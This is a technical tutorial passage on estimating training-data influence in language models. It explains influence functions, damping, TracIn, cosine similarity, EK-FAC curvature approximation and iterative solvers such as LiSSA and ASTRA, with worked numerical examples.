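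The damped inverse Hessian may often be close to a multiple of the identity. *An Isotropic Approach* argues that this happens because most of the Hessian's eigenvalues are near zero, so damping outweighs curvature in most directions. It cites two reports of this in large language models, one of them on a model with 13 billion parameters, and concludes that treating curvature as equal in all directions is a well-grounded approximation for large models.

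That conclusion doesn't follow for influence rankings, because a few steep directions can decide the order. At $\lambda = 10$ in the example, damping is ten times the curvature in the flat direction, yet B still leads because the steep direction keeps most of its extra curvature. Flat directions also appear to matter. Wang and colleagues split the inverse-Hessian-vector product into parts by curvature and found that the low-curvature parts were essential for good influence estimates. Damping shrinks those parts most. In the example, damping of 10 cuts the weight on the flat direction by a factor of 11, but the weight on the steep direction by only about a tenth. If a damped inverse looks like the identity, the damping may be too heavy.

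Choosing a better damping value is hard. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) notes that there may be no ground truth to tune damping against, and that iterative solvers can diverge when it is too small. Both problems make it tempting to choose a larger value.

### TracIn

So far the dot product looks like an influence function without its most important part, the Hessian. TracIn, introduced in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020), derives the same product from the training run, without using a Hessian. It measures how much the query's loss fell each time the model trained on a given example.

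If a model trains on one example at a time, each change in the query's loss can be credited to the example used in that step. For example, the loss might start at 5.0, fall to 4.6 after a step on example A, rise to 4.7 after a step on B, and fall to 4.3 after a second step on A. A's score is then 0.8 and B's is −0.1. These scores add up to 0.7, which is exactly the total fall in the query's loss, whereas influence function scores are not guaranteed to add up this way.

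Measuring these changes directly would require knowing the query before training began. TracIn estimates them instead. A step of plain gradient descent on $z_m$ with learning rate $\eta_t$ moves the parameters by $-\eta_t\, g_m(\theta_t)$, so for a small step the query's loss falls by approximately

$$L_q(\theta_t) - L_q(\theta_{t+1}) \approx \eta_t\; g_q(\theta_t)^\top g_m(\theta_t)$$

When a step uses a batch of $b$ examples, each example's credit is its own dot product divided by $b$. Garima and colleagues checked the approximation on a digit classifier with 240,000 parameters and found a Pearson correlation of 0.978 between the predicted and actual changes per step.

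Replaying every step of a long training run is impractical, so the usual version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints (copies of the parameters from different points in training):

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{TracIn}}(z_m) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\; g_q(\theta_i)^\top g_m(\theta_i)$$

TracIn requires the checkpoints, their learning rates, and the gradients of the training example and the query at each checkpoint. With $k$ checkpoints, it takes about $k$ times as much computation as a single gradient dot product. The derivation assumes that between checkpoints the model sees each example once and the learning rate stays constant. With only the final checkpoint, TracIn reduces to the gradient dot product times a constant. The dot product therefore predicts, up to that constant, how much one more small gradient step on the example would reduce the loss on the query.

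The final checkpoint is often a poor one to use alone. In the digit classifier, scores from a single checkpoint midway through training matched the step-by-step trace better than scores from the last one. Gradients become small late in training as the loss flattens, and an example that the model has learned perfectly has almost no gradient left at the end, however much it influenced the model earlier. Garima and colleagues got better results from checkpoints where the loss was falling quickly than from evenly spaced ones. Different checkpoints also provide different information. When the team searched for mislabelled images with a larger classifier, an early checkpoint found more deer and frogs and a later one found more trucks, probably because the model learned the classes at different times.

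TracIn also handles duplicates differently. In the first-president example, an accurate leave-one-out estimate would give each page a score near zero, but TracIn gives every page a score based on the reductions in loss it produced. However, TracIn doesn't predict what would have happened without a page. It also counts only the immediate effect of a step, not how that step changed the effect of later ones.

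TracIn's derivation uses plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each parameter's step separately. Garima and colleagues expect the checkpoint formula to keep the same form with other optimisers, but according to the 2022 survey, matching momentum and adaptive optimisers would require significant changes to TracIn. If the justification for TracIn is that it traces real training steps, the survey has the stronger case, because an Adam step does not generally point along the example's gradient. A plain dot product therefore no longer gives the first-order change in the query's loss.

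### Large gradients and cosine similarity

If two training examples have gradients that point the same way, but one gradient is ten times as large, its dot product with any query's gradient is also ten times as large. Gradients tend to be large for examples that the model predicts badly, including mislabelled text and outliers, so the same few examples can rank highest for many unrelated queries. Garima and colleagues found that misclassified training examples appeared as strong influences on many different test examples in a text classifier, and they filtered them out to see a clearer pattern.

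Adding a Hessian does not necessarily solve the problem. *Evaluation of Similarity-based Explanations* (2020) found that influence functions, like the gradient dot product, selected training examples with extremely large norms (a norm is the length of a vector). The paper's remedy was to use *cosine similarity*, which divides out both lengths:

$$\cos(g_q, g_m) = \frac{g_q^\top g_m}{\lVert g_q\rVert\,\lVert g_m\rVert}$$

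Cosine similarity uses the same inputs as the dot product and only requires computing their norms as well. The result lies between −1 and 1 and depends only on direction. *Unveiling the Hessian's Connection to the Decision Boundary* (2023) used both measures to compare the gradients of individual examples with the steepest directions of the Hessian. The dot product picked out only examples near the boundary between two classes, where gradients were largest. Cosine similarity also showed the alignment of examples farther away.

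Removing a gradient's length also removes information, because a step on an example with a large gradient moves the model further. Cosine similarity can rank examples by how closely their gradients match the query's, but it does not estimate how much the query's log-probability would change. Scaling can also introduce bias. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled every gradient to length one, after correcting for curvature, and searched for the sentences that most influenced a model's factual answers. About 22% of the top ten results were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single mention of a name more weight in a very short sequence.

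### Directions that most examples share

Even when all gradients have the same length, directions common to most of the training data can outweigh those specific to the query. This happens because the curvature of a language model's Gauss-Newton Hessian along a direction equals the average squared component of the gradient along that direction, if the next tokens come from the model's own predictions. A curvature of 100 therefore means a typical component of about 10, and a curvature of 1 means a typical component of about 1. Example A led under the dot product because of its component of 2 along the steep direction, but that is unusually small for that direction.

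A large product along a steep direction may therefore reflect something the training example shares with much of the corpus. Dividing by the curvature gives these directions less weight. *Steering by Influence* describes this as favouring influence specific to a concept over changes that broadly disturb the model.

Cosine similarity makes no such correction. In the two-direction example, it scores B higher than A, 0.77 to 0.74, but only because A's gradient is longer. If the two curvatures were swapped, the undamped Hessian-aware score would be higher for A, 2.001 to 0.11, while cosine similarity would still be higher for B by the same margin.

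Correcting both problems requires dividing each gradient component by the square root of its curvature before taking the cosine. In the original example, this gives B a score of 0.996 and A a score of 0.53. Sindlinger and colleagues do this in their curvature-based methods, and *RelatIF* (2020) proposes a version of it. Another version of RelatIF divides an influence score by the size of the parameter change that the training example causes. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) points out that heavy damping makes this version rank examples much as cosine similarity does, just as it turns an ordinary influence score into a dot product.

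The same paper reports that cosine similarity selects training images that look like the query, which people find easy to understand, while influence functions often return outliers. However, a training image can resemble the query without having had much effect on the model's answer.

### Splitting a score between layers

A full gradient is a list of the gradients of all the layers, so its dot product is exactly the sum of the layers' dot products:

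$$g_q^\top g_m = \sum_\ell g_{q,\ell}^\top\, g_{m,\ell}$$

Unlike the layer-by-layer Hessian-aware score, this sum involves no approximation. TracIn splits just as exactly, by layer and by checkpoint.

A cosine does not split this way because its denominator contains the norms of the full gradients. For example, a model with two one-parameter layers might have a query gradient of (1, 1) and a training gradient of (10, −1). The layers' dot products are 10 and −1, which add up to the full dot product of 9. The layers' cosines are 1 and −1, which add up to 0, but the cosine of the full gradients is 0.63.

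It is still possible to calculate the cosine for any set of layers $S$ without keeping the gradients themselves. Hinterleitner and colleagues stored the dot products and squared norms for each of 113 weight matrices and combined them afterwards:

$$\cos_S(g_q,g_m) = \frac{\sum_{\ell\in S} g_{q,\ell}^\top g_{m,\ell}}{\sqrt{\sum_{\ell\in S}\lVert g_{q,\ell}\rVert^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{\ell\in S}\lVert g_{m,\ell}\rVert^2}}$$

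Researchers can test many combinations of layers after computing the gradients once. Neither the full dot product nor the full cosine gives the layers equal weight. Vitel and Chhabra (2025) warn in *First is Not Really Better Than Last* that when layer scores are averaged, large scores can overshadow the rest and opposing ones can cancel. Averaging separate cosines for each layer stops a layer from dominating just because its gradients are large, but it also gives a layer that barely affects the query as much weight as one that affects it strongly.

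## Estimating curvature in MLP layers with EK-FAC

A Hessian-aware score needs the inverse of a damped curvature block, $(G_\ell+\lambda I)^{-1}$, for every layer it covers, but each block is too large to invert directly. K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) approximates each block by combining two much smaller matrices. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC to make training faster. *Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (George, Laurent and colleagues, 2018) added a correction that turned it into EK-FAC. Grosse and colleagues were the first to use EK-FAC for influence functions. They applied it only to MLP layers, though it can also handle attention matrices.

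EK-FAC handles each of an MLP layer's two weight matrices separately. For a matrix with $M$ inputs and $P$ outputs, a single token's gradient is the $M \times P$ outer product $a\delta^\top$ of the token's input activations $a$ and output gradient $\delta$, as in the gradient dot product.

### Sampling labels from the model

To fit the approximation, researchers run the model on ordinary training text. At each position, they sample a token $\hat y$ from the model's probability distribution $p$ over the next token, backpropagate as if $\hat y$ were the correct answer, and record $a$ and $\delta$ for each weight matrix. The model still reads the real tokens as input. This is the correct procedure for estimating $G$, though Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that it may look odd for the labels not to match the inputs.

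It works because of a property of the language-modelling loss. The gradient of that loss with respect to the model's raw scores is $p-e_{\hat y}$, where $e_{\hat y}$ has a 1 for the sampled token and 0 everywhere else. Averaging its outer product over the possible samples gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\hat y\sim p}\big[(p-e_{\hat y})(p-e_{\hat y})^\top\big]=\operatorname{diag}(p)-pp^\top=H^{(u)}$$

This is exactly the Hessian of the loss with respect to the outputs, the middle factor in the definition of $G$. The tutorial *Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature (KFAC) From Scratch* (2025) points out that this Hessian does not depend on the label at all. Backpropagation multiplies each output gradient by $\mathbf{J}^\top$, so if $\hat g$ is the full parameter gradient for the sampled labels,

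$$F=\mathbb{E}\big[\hat g\,\hat g^\top\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{J}^\top H^{(u)}\mathbf{J}\big]=G$$

$F$ is the *Fisher information matrix*. It also measures how much a small parameter change $\Delta$ affects the model's predictions, since the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predictions is about $\frac12\Delta^\top F\Delta$. That divergence is the first term of the PBRF, so the same matrix appears there. Grosse and colleagues note that $F$ and $G$ match only if the loss is summed over tokens, not averaged.

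An example with a two-token vocabulary shows why the labels have to come from the model. If the model gives the tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the curvature with respect to the first token's raw score is $0.9\times0.1=0.09$. With labels sampled from the model, the gradient is −0.1 nine times out of ten and 0.9 otherwise, so its average square is also 0.09. With the real next token as the label, the squared gradient would be 0.01 if the likely token came next and 0.81 if the unlikely one did.

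The matrix built from real labels is the *empirical Fisher*. Martens and Grosse warn that it isn't equivalent to $G$, but George and colleagues used it in all their training experiments, so you can't tell from the name EK-FAC which matrix a piece of software approximates.

An exact average over labels would take a backward pass for every token in the vocabulary. Martens and Grosse found that one backward pass with a sampled label was enough for a good estimate in their networks.

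### Separating the layers

K-FAC first assumes that the sampled gradients of different weight matrices are uncorrelated, so $G$ has one block per matrix, $G_\ell=\mathbb{E}[\hat g_\ell\,\hat g_\ell^\top]$, and zeros everywhere else. Hong and colleagues describe the discarded terms as measuring how similarly two layers' parameters change the model's outputs.

Layers of a real network do overlap in this way. But the influence formula uses the inverse of the curvature matrix, and ignoring the overlap may cause less error there. Martens and Grosse examined a small digit classifier with hidden layers of 20 units. Keeping only the diagonal blocks approximated the K-FAC matrix rather poorly, but inverting those blocks approximated its inverse reasonably well. Ignoring the overlap also has some theoretical support. Hong and colleagues cite a proof that the cross-layer terms shrink relative to the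 rest as the number of output classes grows, and a language model has one class for every token in its vocabulary. However, the proof covers only linear models and networks with one hidden layer, before any training.

### Forming the two covariance matrices

Written out row by row as one long vector, a single token's gradient is the Kronecker product $a\otimes\delta$. (The Kronecker product of two matrices, $A\otimes S$, replaces each entry of $A$ with that entry times a full copy of $S$.) The curvature block for one weight matrix is therefore

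$$G_\ell=\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\otimes\delta\delta^\top\big]\;\approx\;\mathbb{E}\big[aa^\top\big]\otimes\mathbb{E}\big[\delta\delta^\top\big]=A\otimes S$$

$A$ is an $M\times M$ matrix of average products between input activations, and $S$ is a $P\times P$ matrix of average products between output gradients. Both are covariance matrices computed without subtracting the means.

The approximation in the middle comes from the second assumption, that activations are independent of output gradients. Martens and Grosse call it a "major approximation" and doubt that it would be exact under any realistic conditions. The error would be zero if activations and gradients were jointly Gaussian, but Martens and Grosse know of no argument that they should be.

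The assumption makes the block easy to invert, because $(A\otimes S)^{-1}=A^{-1}\otimes S^{-1}$. For a 1,024 by 4,096 weight matrix, inverting the full block would take on the order of $7\times10^{19}$ operations, while inverting $A$ and $S$ takes about $7\times10^{10}$, a billion times fewer. The inverses are computed once per model and reused for every query.

K-FAC can misestimate curvature when a layer's activations and output gradients aren't independent. For example, a layer might have a single weight, with an activation and output gradient that both have magnitude 2 for half the tokens and 0 for the rest. The weight's gradient then has magnitude $2\times2=4$ for half the tokens and 0 for the rest, so the true curvature is $(16+0)/2=8$. K-FAC instead averages the squared activations and squared output gradients separately, then multiplies the averages. Both averages are 2, so it estimates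 the curvature as 4.

K-FAC can also overestimate curvature. If half the tokens had activation 2 and gradient 0, and the other half had activation 0 and gradient 2, the weight's gradient would always be zero, and so would the true curvature. K-FAC's estimate would still be 4, because the two separate averages haven't changed. In a more realistic example from Hong and colleagues, K-FAC cannot represent a parameter that rarely activates and also rarely receives a large gradient.

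### Re-measuring the curvature

EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds but replaces its curvature values. The first step is to split each covariance matrix into eigenvectors and eigenvalues:

$$A=Q_A\Lambda_AQ_A^\top,\qquad S=Q_S\Lambda_SQ_S^\top$$

Each pair of eigenvectors, one from $A$ and one from $S$, defines a direction in the space of weights, and there are $MP$ such pairs. K-FAC takes the curvature along a direction to be the product of the two eigenvalues. But $MP$ is just the number of weights in the matrix, so there is room to measure and store a separate value for every direction. This takes another set of sampled gradients. If $D$ is a sampled gradient for the weights, as an $M\times P$ matrix, the new curvature values are

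$$\Lambda_{ij}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Q_A^\top D\,Q_S\big)_{ij}^2\Big]$$

and the approximation of the block becomes

$$\hat G_\ell=(Q_A\otimes Q_S)\,\operatorname{diag}(\Lambda)\,(Q_A\otimes Q_S)^\top$$

In the one-weight case there is only one direction, and its average squared gradient is 8, so EK-FAC gets the right answer.

With more weights, EK-FAC still measures curvature correctly along its chosen directions, but these may not be the eigenvectors of the true curvature matrix. For example, in a weight matrix with two inputs and one output, half the tokens might have activations (2, 1) and an output gradient of 2, and the other half activations (2, −1) and an output gradient of 0. The true curvature is then 10 along (2, 1) and zero along (1, −2). But the eigenvectors of $A$ lie along the original axes, where EK-FAC correctly measures curvatures of 8 and 2. From these it infers a curvature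 of 3.2 along (1, −2) instead of zero. Hong and colleagues describe the correction as rescaling the coordinates without rotating them.

George and colleagues proved that EK-FAC is at least as close to the true matrix as K-FAC, measured by the sum of squared differences between entries. Rotating the true matrix and its approximation into the Kronecker directions doesn't change this distance. In those coordinates, K-FAC and EK-FAC are both diagonal, so they have the same off-diagonal errors, but EK-FAC's diagonal entries are exact. George and colleagues also found, in a small digit network, that gradient components were far less correlated in these directions than in the original coordinates, which suggests that the off-diagonal errors were modest there.

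The theorem is about the matrix, but an influence score depends on the matrix's inverse. George and colleagues acknowledge that a better approximation of the matrix does not guarantee a better inverse-matrix-vector product. Overestimating the curvature by 0.01 hardly matters along a direction where the true curvature is 100, but where the true curvature is 0.01, it halves that direction's contribution to the score.

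### Sequences with many tokens

So far each gradient has come from one token. The training sequences that Grosse and colleagues scored have 512, and all of them pass through the same weights, so the sequence's gradient is a sum:

$$D=\sum_{t=1}^{T}a_t\,\delta_t^\top$$

The curvature depends on how correlated the tokens' gradients are. If they are independent, the average squared gradient of a sequence is $T$ times that of one token. If they are all identical, it is $T^2$ times that of one token, which for a 512-token sequence is 512 times larger than in the independent case. A single correction factor could fix either case, but real text is probably a mixture of the two. Grosse and colleagues suggest that directions related to grammatical roles may be nearly independent from token to token, while directions related to a passage's topic stay correlated over long distances.

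EK-FAC handles correlations between tokens in two stages. It treats the tokens as independent when fitting $A$ and $S$, which is the third assumption, but re-measures the curvature values using the full sampled gradient $D$, summing over tokens before squaring. The eigenvectors may therefore be poorly chosen, but the curvature along each of them includes the correlations between tokens. Suppose a sequence has two tokens, each with a gradient of 1 or −1 along some direction. The re-measured value is 2 if the signs are independent, 4 if they always agree and 0 if they always differ. K-FAC with independent tokens would give the same value in all three cases.

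Eschenhagen, Immer and colleagues (2023), in *Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature for Modern Neural Network Architectures*, call the independent-token version "K-FAC-expand". They prove that it is exact for deep linear networks whose loss has a separate term for each token, as a language model's does. Transformers are not linear, and Eschenhagen and colleagues criticize earlier work, including that of Grosse and colleagues, for applying this version to them "without discussion or motivation". That is a little unfair to Grosse and colleagues, who explain the problem and use the re-measuring step to reduce it, though they acknowledge that the step is only a partial fix because it misses correlations between tokens that don't line up with the eigenvectors.

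### Damping and applying the inverse

Grosse and colleagues set the damping separately for each weight matrix, at a tenth of its average curvature:

$$\lambda_\ell=0.1\times\frac{1}{MP}\sum_{i,j}\Lambda_{ij}$$

This keeps the damping in proportion to each layer's curvature, which can differ greatly between layers. In the PBRF, the proximity penalty is therefore stronger for parameters in layers with higher curvature.

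Damping set to a tenth of the average curvature can exceed the curvature of most directions, because a few steep directions can raise the average a great deal. Suppose 1% of a layer's directions have a curvature of 100 and the rest have 0.01. The average is about 1, so the damping is about 0.1, ten times the curvature of nearly every direction. The steep directions still have about 900 times the damped curvature of the flat ones, so the result is very different from a plain dot product. But the differences among the flat directions almost disappear, since curvatures of 0.01 and 0.001 become 0.11 and 0.10. That could matter, because Wang and colleagues found that influence estimates depend heavily on low-curvature directions.

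Damping is one place where EK-FAC is simpler than K-FAC. The sum $A\otimes S+\lambda I$ is no longer a single Kronecker product, so inverting $A$ and $S$ separately doesn't work. Martens and Grosse got round this by adding a constant to each of the two matrices:

$$\big(A+\pi\sqrt{\lambda}\,I\big)\otimes\Big(S+\tfrac{1}{\pi}\sqrt{\lambda}\,I\Big)$$

where $\pi$ here is a number that balances the sizes of $A$ and $S$. Multiplying this out gives the desired matrix plus two unwanted terms. In training it often worked better than exact damping, for reasons they call "somewhat mysterious", but that is no evidence that it would improve an influence score. With EK-FAC, adding $\lambda_\ell$ to every entry of $\Lambda$ gives exact damping of $\hat G_\ell$.

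The last step applies the damped inverse to the query's gradient. Unlike the gradients used for fitting, this one comes from the query's actual completion. If $V$ is the gradient for one weight matrix, arranged as an $M\times P$ matrix, then

$$(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}g_{q,\ell}\;\;\longleftrightarrow\;\;Q_A\left[\frac{Q_A^\top V\,Q_S}{\Lambda+\lambda_\ell}\right]Q_S^\top$$

where the division is entry by entry. The formula rotates the gradient into the Kronecker directions, divides each component by its damped curvature, and rotates the result back. Anyone implementing it should take care with the transposes, some of which Grosse and colleagues swap in their printed version. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models*, give them correctly.

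Each new query needs only these few matrix multiplications, whereas an iterative solver starts again for every query.

Bao and colleagues extend the procedure to fine-tuned models. They multiply the query's gradient by the inverse curvature matrix of the fine-tuning loss, then by that of the pretraining loss, and take the dot product with the pretraining example's gradient. The derivation assumes that fine-tuning leaves the parameters close to their pretrained values. On their fact-tracing benchmark, the two-stage version did better than the single-stage one.

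### Storage

EK-FAC has to store the eigenvectors of $A$ and $S$, along with the re-measured curvature values. The table gives their sizes for a 1,024 by 4,096 weight matrix, which has 4,194,304 weights.

| What is in memory | Dimensions | Numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Full curvature block | 4,194,304 × 4,194,304 | about $1.8\times10^{13}$ |
| Eigenvectors of $A$ | 1,024 × 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Eigenvectors of $S$ | 4,096 × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |
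| Curvature values $\Lambda$ | 1,024 × 4,096 | 4,194,304 |
| EK-FAC in total | | 22,020,096 |

At four bytes per number, the full block would take up about 70 terabytes and EK-FAC takes up 88 megabytes. Relative to the weights themselves, the storage is

$$1+\frac{P}{M}+\frac{M}{P}$$

which is 5.25 in this case. The ratio depends only on the matrix's shape. It is lowest for a square matrix, at 3, and grows as the two sides become more unequal.

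Storing several times the size of the weights still takes a lot of memory for a large model, so for their 52-billion-parameter model, Grosse and colleagues divided $A$ and $S$ into two diagonal blocks each and set the entries outside the blocks to zero. This halves the storage for the covariance matrices and their eigenvectors. In the example above, it would reduce the total from 5.25 to about 3.1 times the weights. The method now also assumes independence within a layer, between the first half of the inputs or outputs and the second half. Because the order of an MLP layer's hidden units is arbitrary, it is largely a matter of chance which correlations are removed. Grosse and colleagues tested this approximation on five queries with an 810-million-parameter model. It saved substantial memory, and the scores correlated only slightly less well with those from full EK-FAC.

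Their other saving is the rank-32 compression of query gradients, which makes query batching possible. A query's gradient is a sum of one outer product per token, so before any curvature correction its rank is at most the number of tokens in the query. Undamped K-FAC would preserve that rank, because it only multiplies the gradient by a matrix on each side. EK-FAC's entry-by-entry division does not preserve it, so the low-rank version is an approximation:

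$$Q_A\left[\frac{Q_A^\top V\,Q_S}{\Lambda+\lambda_\ell}\right]Q_S^\top\;\approx\;\sum_{k=1}^{32}u_k w_k^\top$$

The 32 pairs of vectors also simplify the final dot product. For one weight matrix, a training sequence contributes $\sum_t\sum_k(u_k^\top a_t)(w_k^\top\delta_t)$, which can be computed from the sequence's activations and output gradients without forming the full weight gradient.

### Splitting a score by layer and by token

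The layer-by-layer sum can be split further, because the training gradient is itself a sum over token positions:

$$\mathcal{I}(z_m)\approx\sum_{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{T}g_{q,\ell}^\top\,(\hat G_\ell+\lambda_\ell I)^{-1}\,g_{m,\ell,t}$$

Here $g_{m,\ell,t}$ is the part of the training gradient that comes from position $t$ in matrix $\ell$. The result is a table with a row for each matrix and a column for each token. Summing a row gives that matrix's share of the influence, and summing a column gives that token's share.

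The split by layer is this clean only because K-FAC omits the curvature between layers. Suppose two layers have one weight each, with a curvature of 2 for each weight and a cross-term of 1 between them. The query's gradient is (1, 1) and the training example's is (1, 0). With the full matrix, the layers contribute 2/3 and −1/3, for a total of 1/3. The second layer contributes even though the example has no gradient there, because its weight adjusts when the first layer's weight moves. Without the cross-term, the contributions are 1/2 and 0. A layer's share under EK-FAC therefore excludes these adjustments between layers.

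Splitting influence by token adds no further approximation, but the result is easy to misread. A token's share is the contribution of the weight update at its position, and that update depends on the rest of the sequence, because the activations there carry information from earlier tokens and the output gradient carries information from later predictions. Grosse and colleagues give the example of attention heads that gather information at punctuation marks. A full stop could then have a large share of the influence, even if deleting it would matter much less than deleting the words before it.

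The shares are also shifted by one position, because the update at each token comes from predicting the next one. If a passage is influential because it teaches the model to predict "George" after "President", the share is assigned to "President". Grosse and colleagues found the signs of individual tokens' shares hard to interpret, and used the shares mainly to see which phrase or sentence in a long passage matters.

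They also use it to flag suspicious results. Sequences whose influence came almost entirely from a few tokens often looked irrelevant to the query. They measure this concentration by dividing the square root of the sum of the squared token shares by the sum of the shares' absolute values. The ratio is 1 when one token has all the influence, 0.71 when two tokens share it equally and 0.58 when three do. They treat sequences with a ratio above 2/3 as spurious, though they do not know whether these reflect errors in the method or real influence.

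To get closer to the effect of removing a token, Grosse and colleagues separate its two roles, as something the model has to predict and as context for later predictions. For the first role, they remove the token's term from the loss but leave the token in the text. Calculating this for every token would seem to need a separate gradient each time, but there is a shortcut. They move the parameters a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction $v=(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla f(\theta)$, which makes the query's completion more likely, and check how much more likely each training token becomes:

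$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{output}}(t)\approx\frac{\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t};\,\theta+\alpha v)-\log p(z_t\mid z_{<t};\,\theta)}{\alpha}$$

Running the model once with each set of parameters gives the values for all the tokens in a sequence. To measure a token's role as context, the researchers calculate the effect of scaling down its embedding towards zero, where the embedding is the vector that represents the token at the model's input. They were not satisfied with this definition, since a zero vector is not the same as a missing word, but computing the effect takes only two backward passes.

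The two measures gave sensible results for the prompt "Water is composed of" with the completion "hydrogen and oxygen". The most influential sequence for the 52-billion-parameter model was a passage about hydrogen cars that contains almost the same sentence. In that passage, "water" was the most influential token as context and "hydrogen" was the most influential as a prediction.

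## Iterative, projected and sampling-based estimates

EK-FAC assumes a structure that makes the curvature matrix easy to invert, but the true matrix has that structure only approximately, and extra compute doesn't remove the resulting error. Other methods don't assume this structure. Some solve for the inverse-Hessian-vector product iteratively, and others project the gradients to fewer dimensions so that the curvature matrix is small enough to invert directly. Another avoids the inverse by measuring how the losses vary across parameters sampled near the trained ones.

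### Conjugate gradient and LiSSA

An iterative solver treats the vector it is looking for, $u=(G+\lambda I)^{-1}g_q$, as the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function:

$$\tfrac12\,u^\top(G+\lambda I)\,u-u^\top g_q$$

The slope of this function is $(G+\lambda I)u-g_q$, which is zero exactly when $u$ is the solution. The solver adjusts $u$ to lower the function until the slope is close to zero. Each step needs the product of $G$ with one vector, but doesn't need the full matrix $G$.

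*Conjugate gradient* chooses each step so that it doesn't undo the progress of earlier ones. With two parameters it reaches the exact answer in two steps, and on larger problems it usually gets close in far fewer steps than there are parameters. Every step must multiply by the same matrix, so each one has to go through all the data that define $G$. Wang and colleagues note that the method works poorly when the matrix products come from small random batches. It is therefore better suited to computing reference scores on small models.

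*LiSSA* (linear time stochastic second-order algorithm), which Koh and Liang brought to influence functions, does work with small batches. Its recursion is

$$u_t=u_{t-1}-\eta\big[(\tilde G_t+\lambda I)\,u_{t-1}-g_q\big]$$

where $\tilde G_t$ is the curvature of a fresh random batch and $\eta$ is the step size. The recursion converges on average if $\eta<1/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of $G$. Each step then multiplies the average error by at most $1-\eta\lambda$. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, the memory needed grows only in proportion to the number of parameters.

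The steepest direction limits the step size, and the flattest one determines how many steps the solver needs. In the earlier example, the curvatures were 100 and 1, the query's gradient was (1, 1), and examples A and B had gradients (2, 0.1) and (0.1, 1). With no damping, a step size of 0.01 and a start from zero, the scores develop like this:

| Steps | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.011 |
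| 10 | 0.030 | 0.097 |
| 100 | 0.083 | 0.635 |
| 500 | 0.119 | 0.994 |
| Exact answer | 0.120 | 1.001 |

After one step, the scores are the gradient dot products multiplied by 0.01, so A scores higher. After ten steps, they are close to the 0.027 and 0.092 from damping of 10. Wang and colleagues derive the general rule that stopping after $J$ steps acts roughly like adding $1/(\eta J)$ to the damping. A researcher who stops early to save compute therefore gets a more heavily damped score than intended.

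This may be part of the reason for LiSSA's poor reputation. Wang and colleagues mention published comparisons in which LiSSA did worse than a plain dot product, and Basu and colleagues doubted that it converges for large networks. In *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions*, Klochkov and Liu (2024) argue that researchers had been choosing LiSSA's settings without guidance. They derive the settings from the largest eigenvalue and the trace (the sum of the eigenvalues) of $G$, and estimate both from products of $G$ with random vectors.

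Their analysis also requires a large enough batch, because noise from tiny batches can stop the recursion from settling even when the step size is small enough. Under an assumption about that noise, a batch needs at least about $2\,\mathrm{Tr}(G)/\sigma_{\max}$ tokens. This came to between 30 and 200 tokens for the language models they measured, so one ordinary sequence is enough. They recommend at least 500 steps for the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT model, and 1,000 and 2,000 steps for two 7-billion-parameter models. Each step takes three forward passes and one backward pass, and their code runs the 7-billion-parameter models on a single machine with four processors.

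Those step counts assume very heavy damping of 5, more than 500,000 times the OPT model's average curvature of about 0.000009. The eigenvalues of the model's $G$ are all nonnegative and add up to about 12,000, so the curvature can exceed the damping in at most about 2,400 of its 1.3 billion directions. The number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping $\lambda$, so damping at a tenth of the average curvature, as Grosse and colleagues used, would take around two billion steps. Klochkov and Liu say that LiSSA is feasible for large models only with enough damping.

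Klochkov and Liu wrote ten factual sentences and a paraphrase of each with the help of a chatbot, then compared the sentences' gradients in the OPT model with and without the inverse Hessian. Although it corrected only a few steep directions, the inverse Hessian generally made the gradients of unrelated sentences less similar, so the true paraphrases were easier to pick out. Klochkov and Liu suggest that the steepest directions may represent sentence structure and general coherence, which most text shares.

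Klochkov and Liu also compared LiSSA with the PBRF on two image classifiers. For some training images the two agreed closely, and for others both gave values near zero. In a third group both gave large values that didn't match, perhaps because the PBRF optimisation had moved the parameters too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. They recommend LiSSA mainly as a check on faster methods. Wider use would take a lot of computation because LiSSA has to restart for every query.

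### Speeding up the solver with EK-FAC

ASTRA, the method that Wang and colleagues introduced, uses EK-FAC to make LiSSA's steps more effective. It multiplies each step by the damped EK-FAC inverse:

$$u_t=u_{t-1}-\alpha\,(\hat G+\lambda I)^{-1}\big[(\tilde G_t+\lambda I)\,u_{t-1}-g_q\big]$$

Here $\hat G$ is the EK-FAC approximation and $\alpha$ is the step size. The bracketed term is the same as in LiSSA, so the recursion still converges to the solution of $(G+\lambda I)u=g_q$. Errors in $\hat G$ affect how fast it converges but not the solution. ASTRA starts from the EK-FAC estimate and corrects it with each step.

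Suppose EK-FAC estimates the curvatures of 100 and 1 as 80 and 2. Dividing the true values by the estimates gives 1.25 and 0.5, which reduces the ratio between the steepest and flattest directions from 100 to 2.5. With a step size of 0.8, the first step solves the steep direction, and each step shrinks the error in the flat direction by 40%. Ten steps starting from zero then get about as close to the solution as 500 steps of LiSSA.

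Wang and colleagues used the LDS to test ASTRA in seven settings. Two were small regression problems, and three were image classification tasks with MLPs. In one of the classification tasks, 30% of the labels were random and training stopped early. The other two settings used ResNet-9, a convolutional image classifier, and GPT-2 fine-tuned on 4,656 sequences from Wikipedia. ASTRA ran for 300 iterations per query on GPT-2 and 200 in the other settings.

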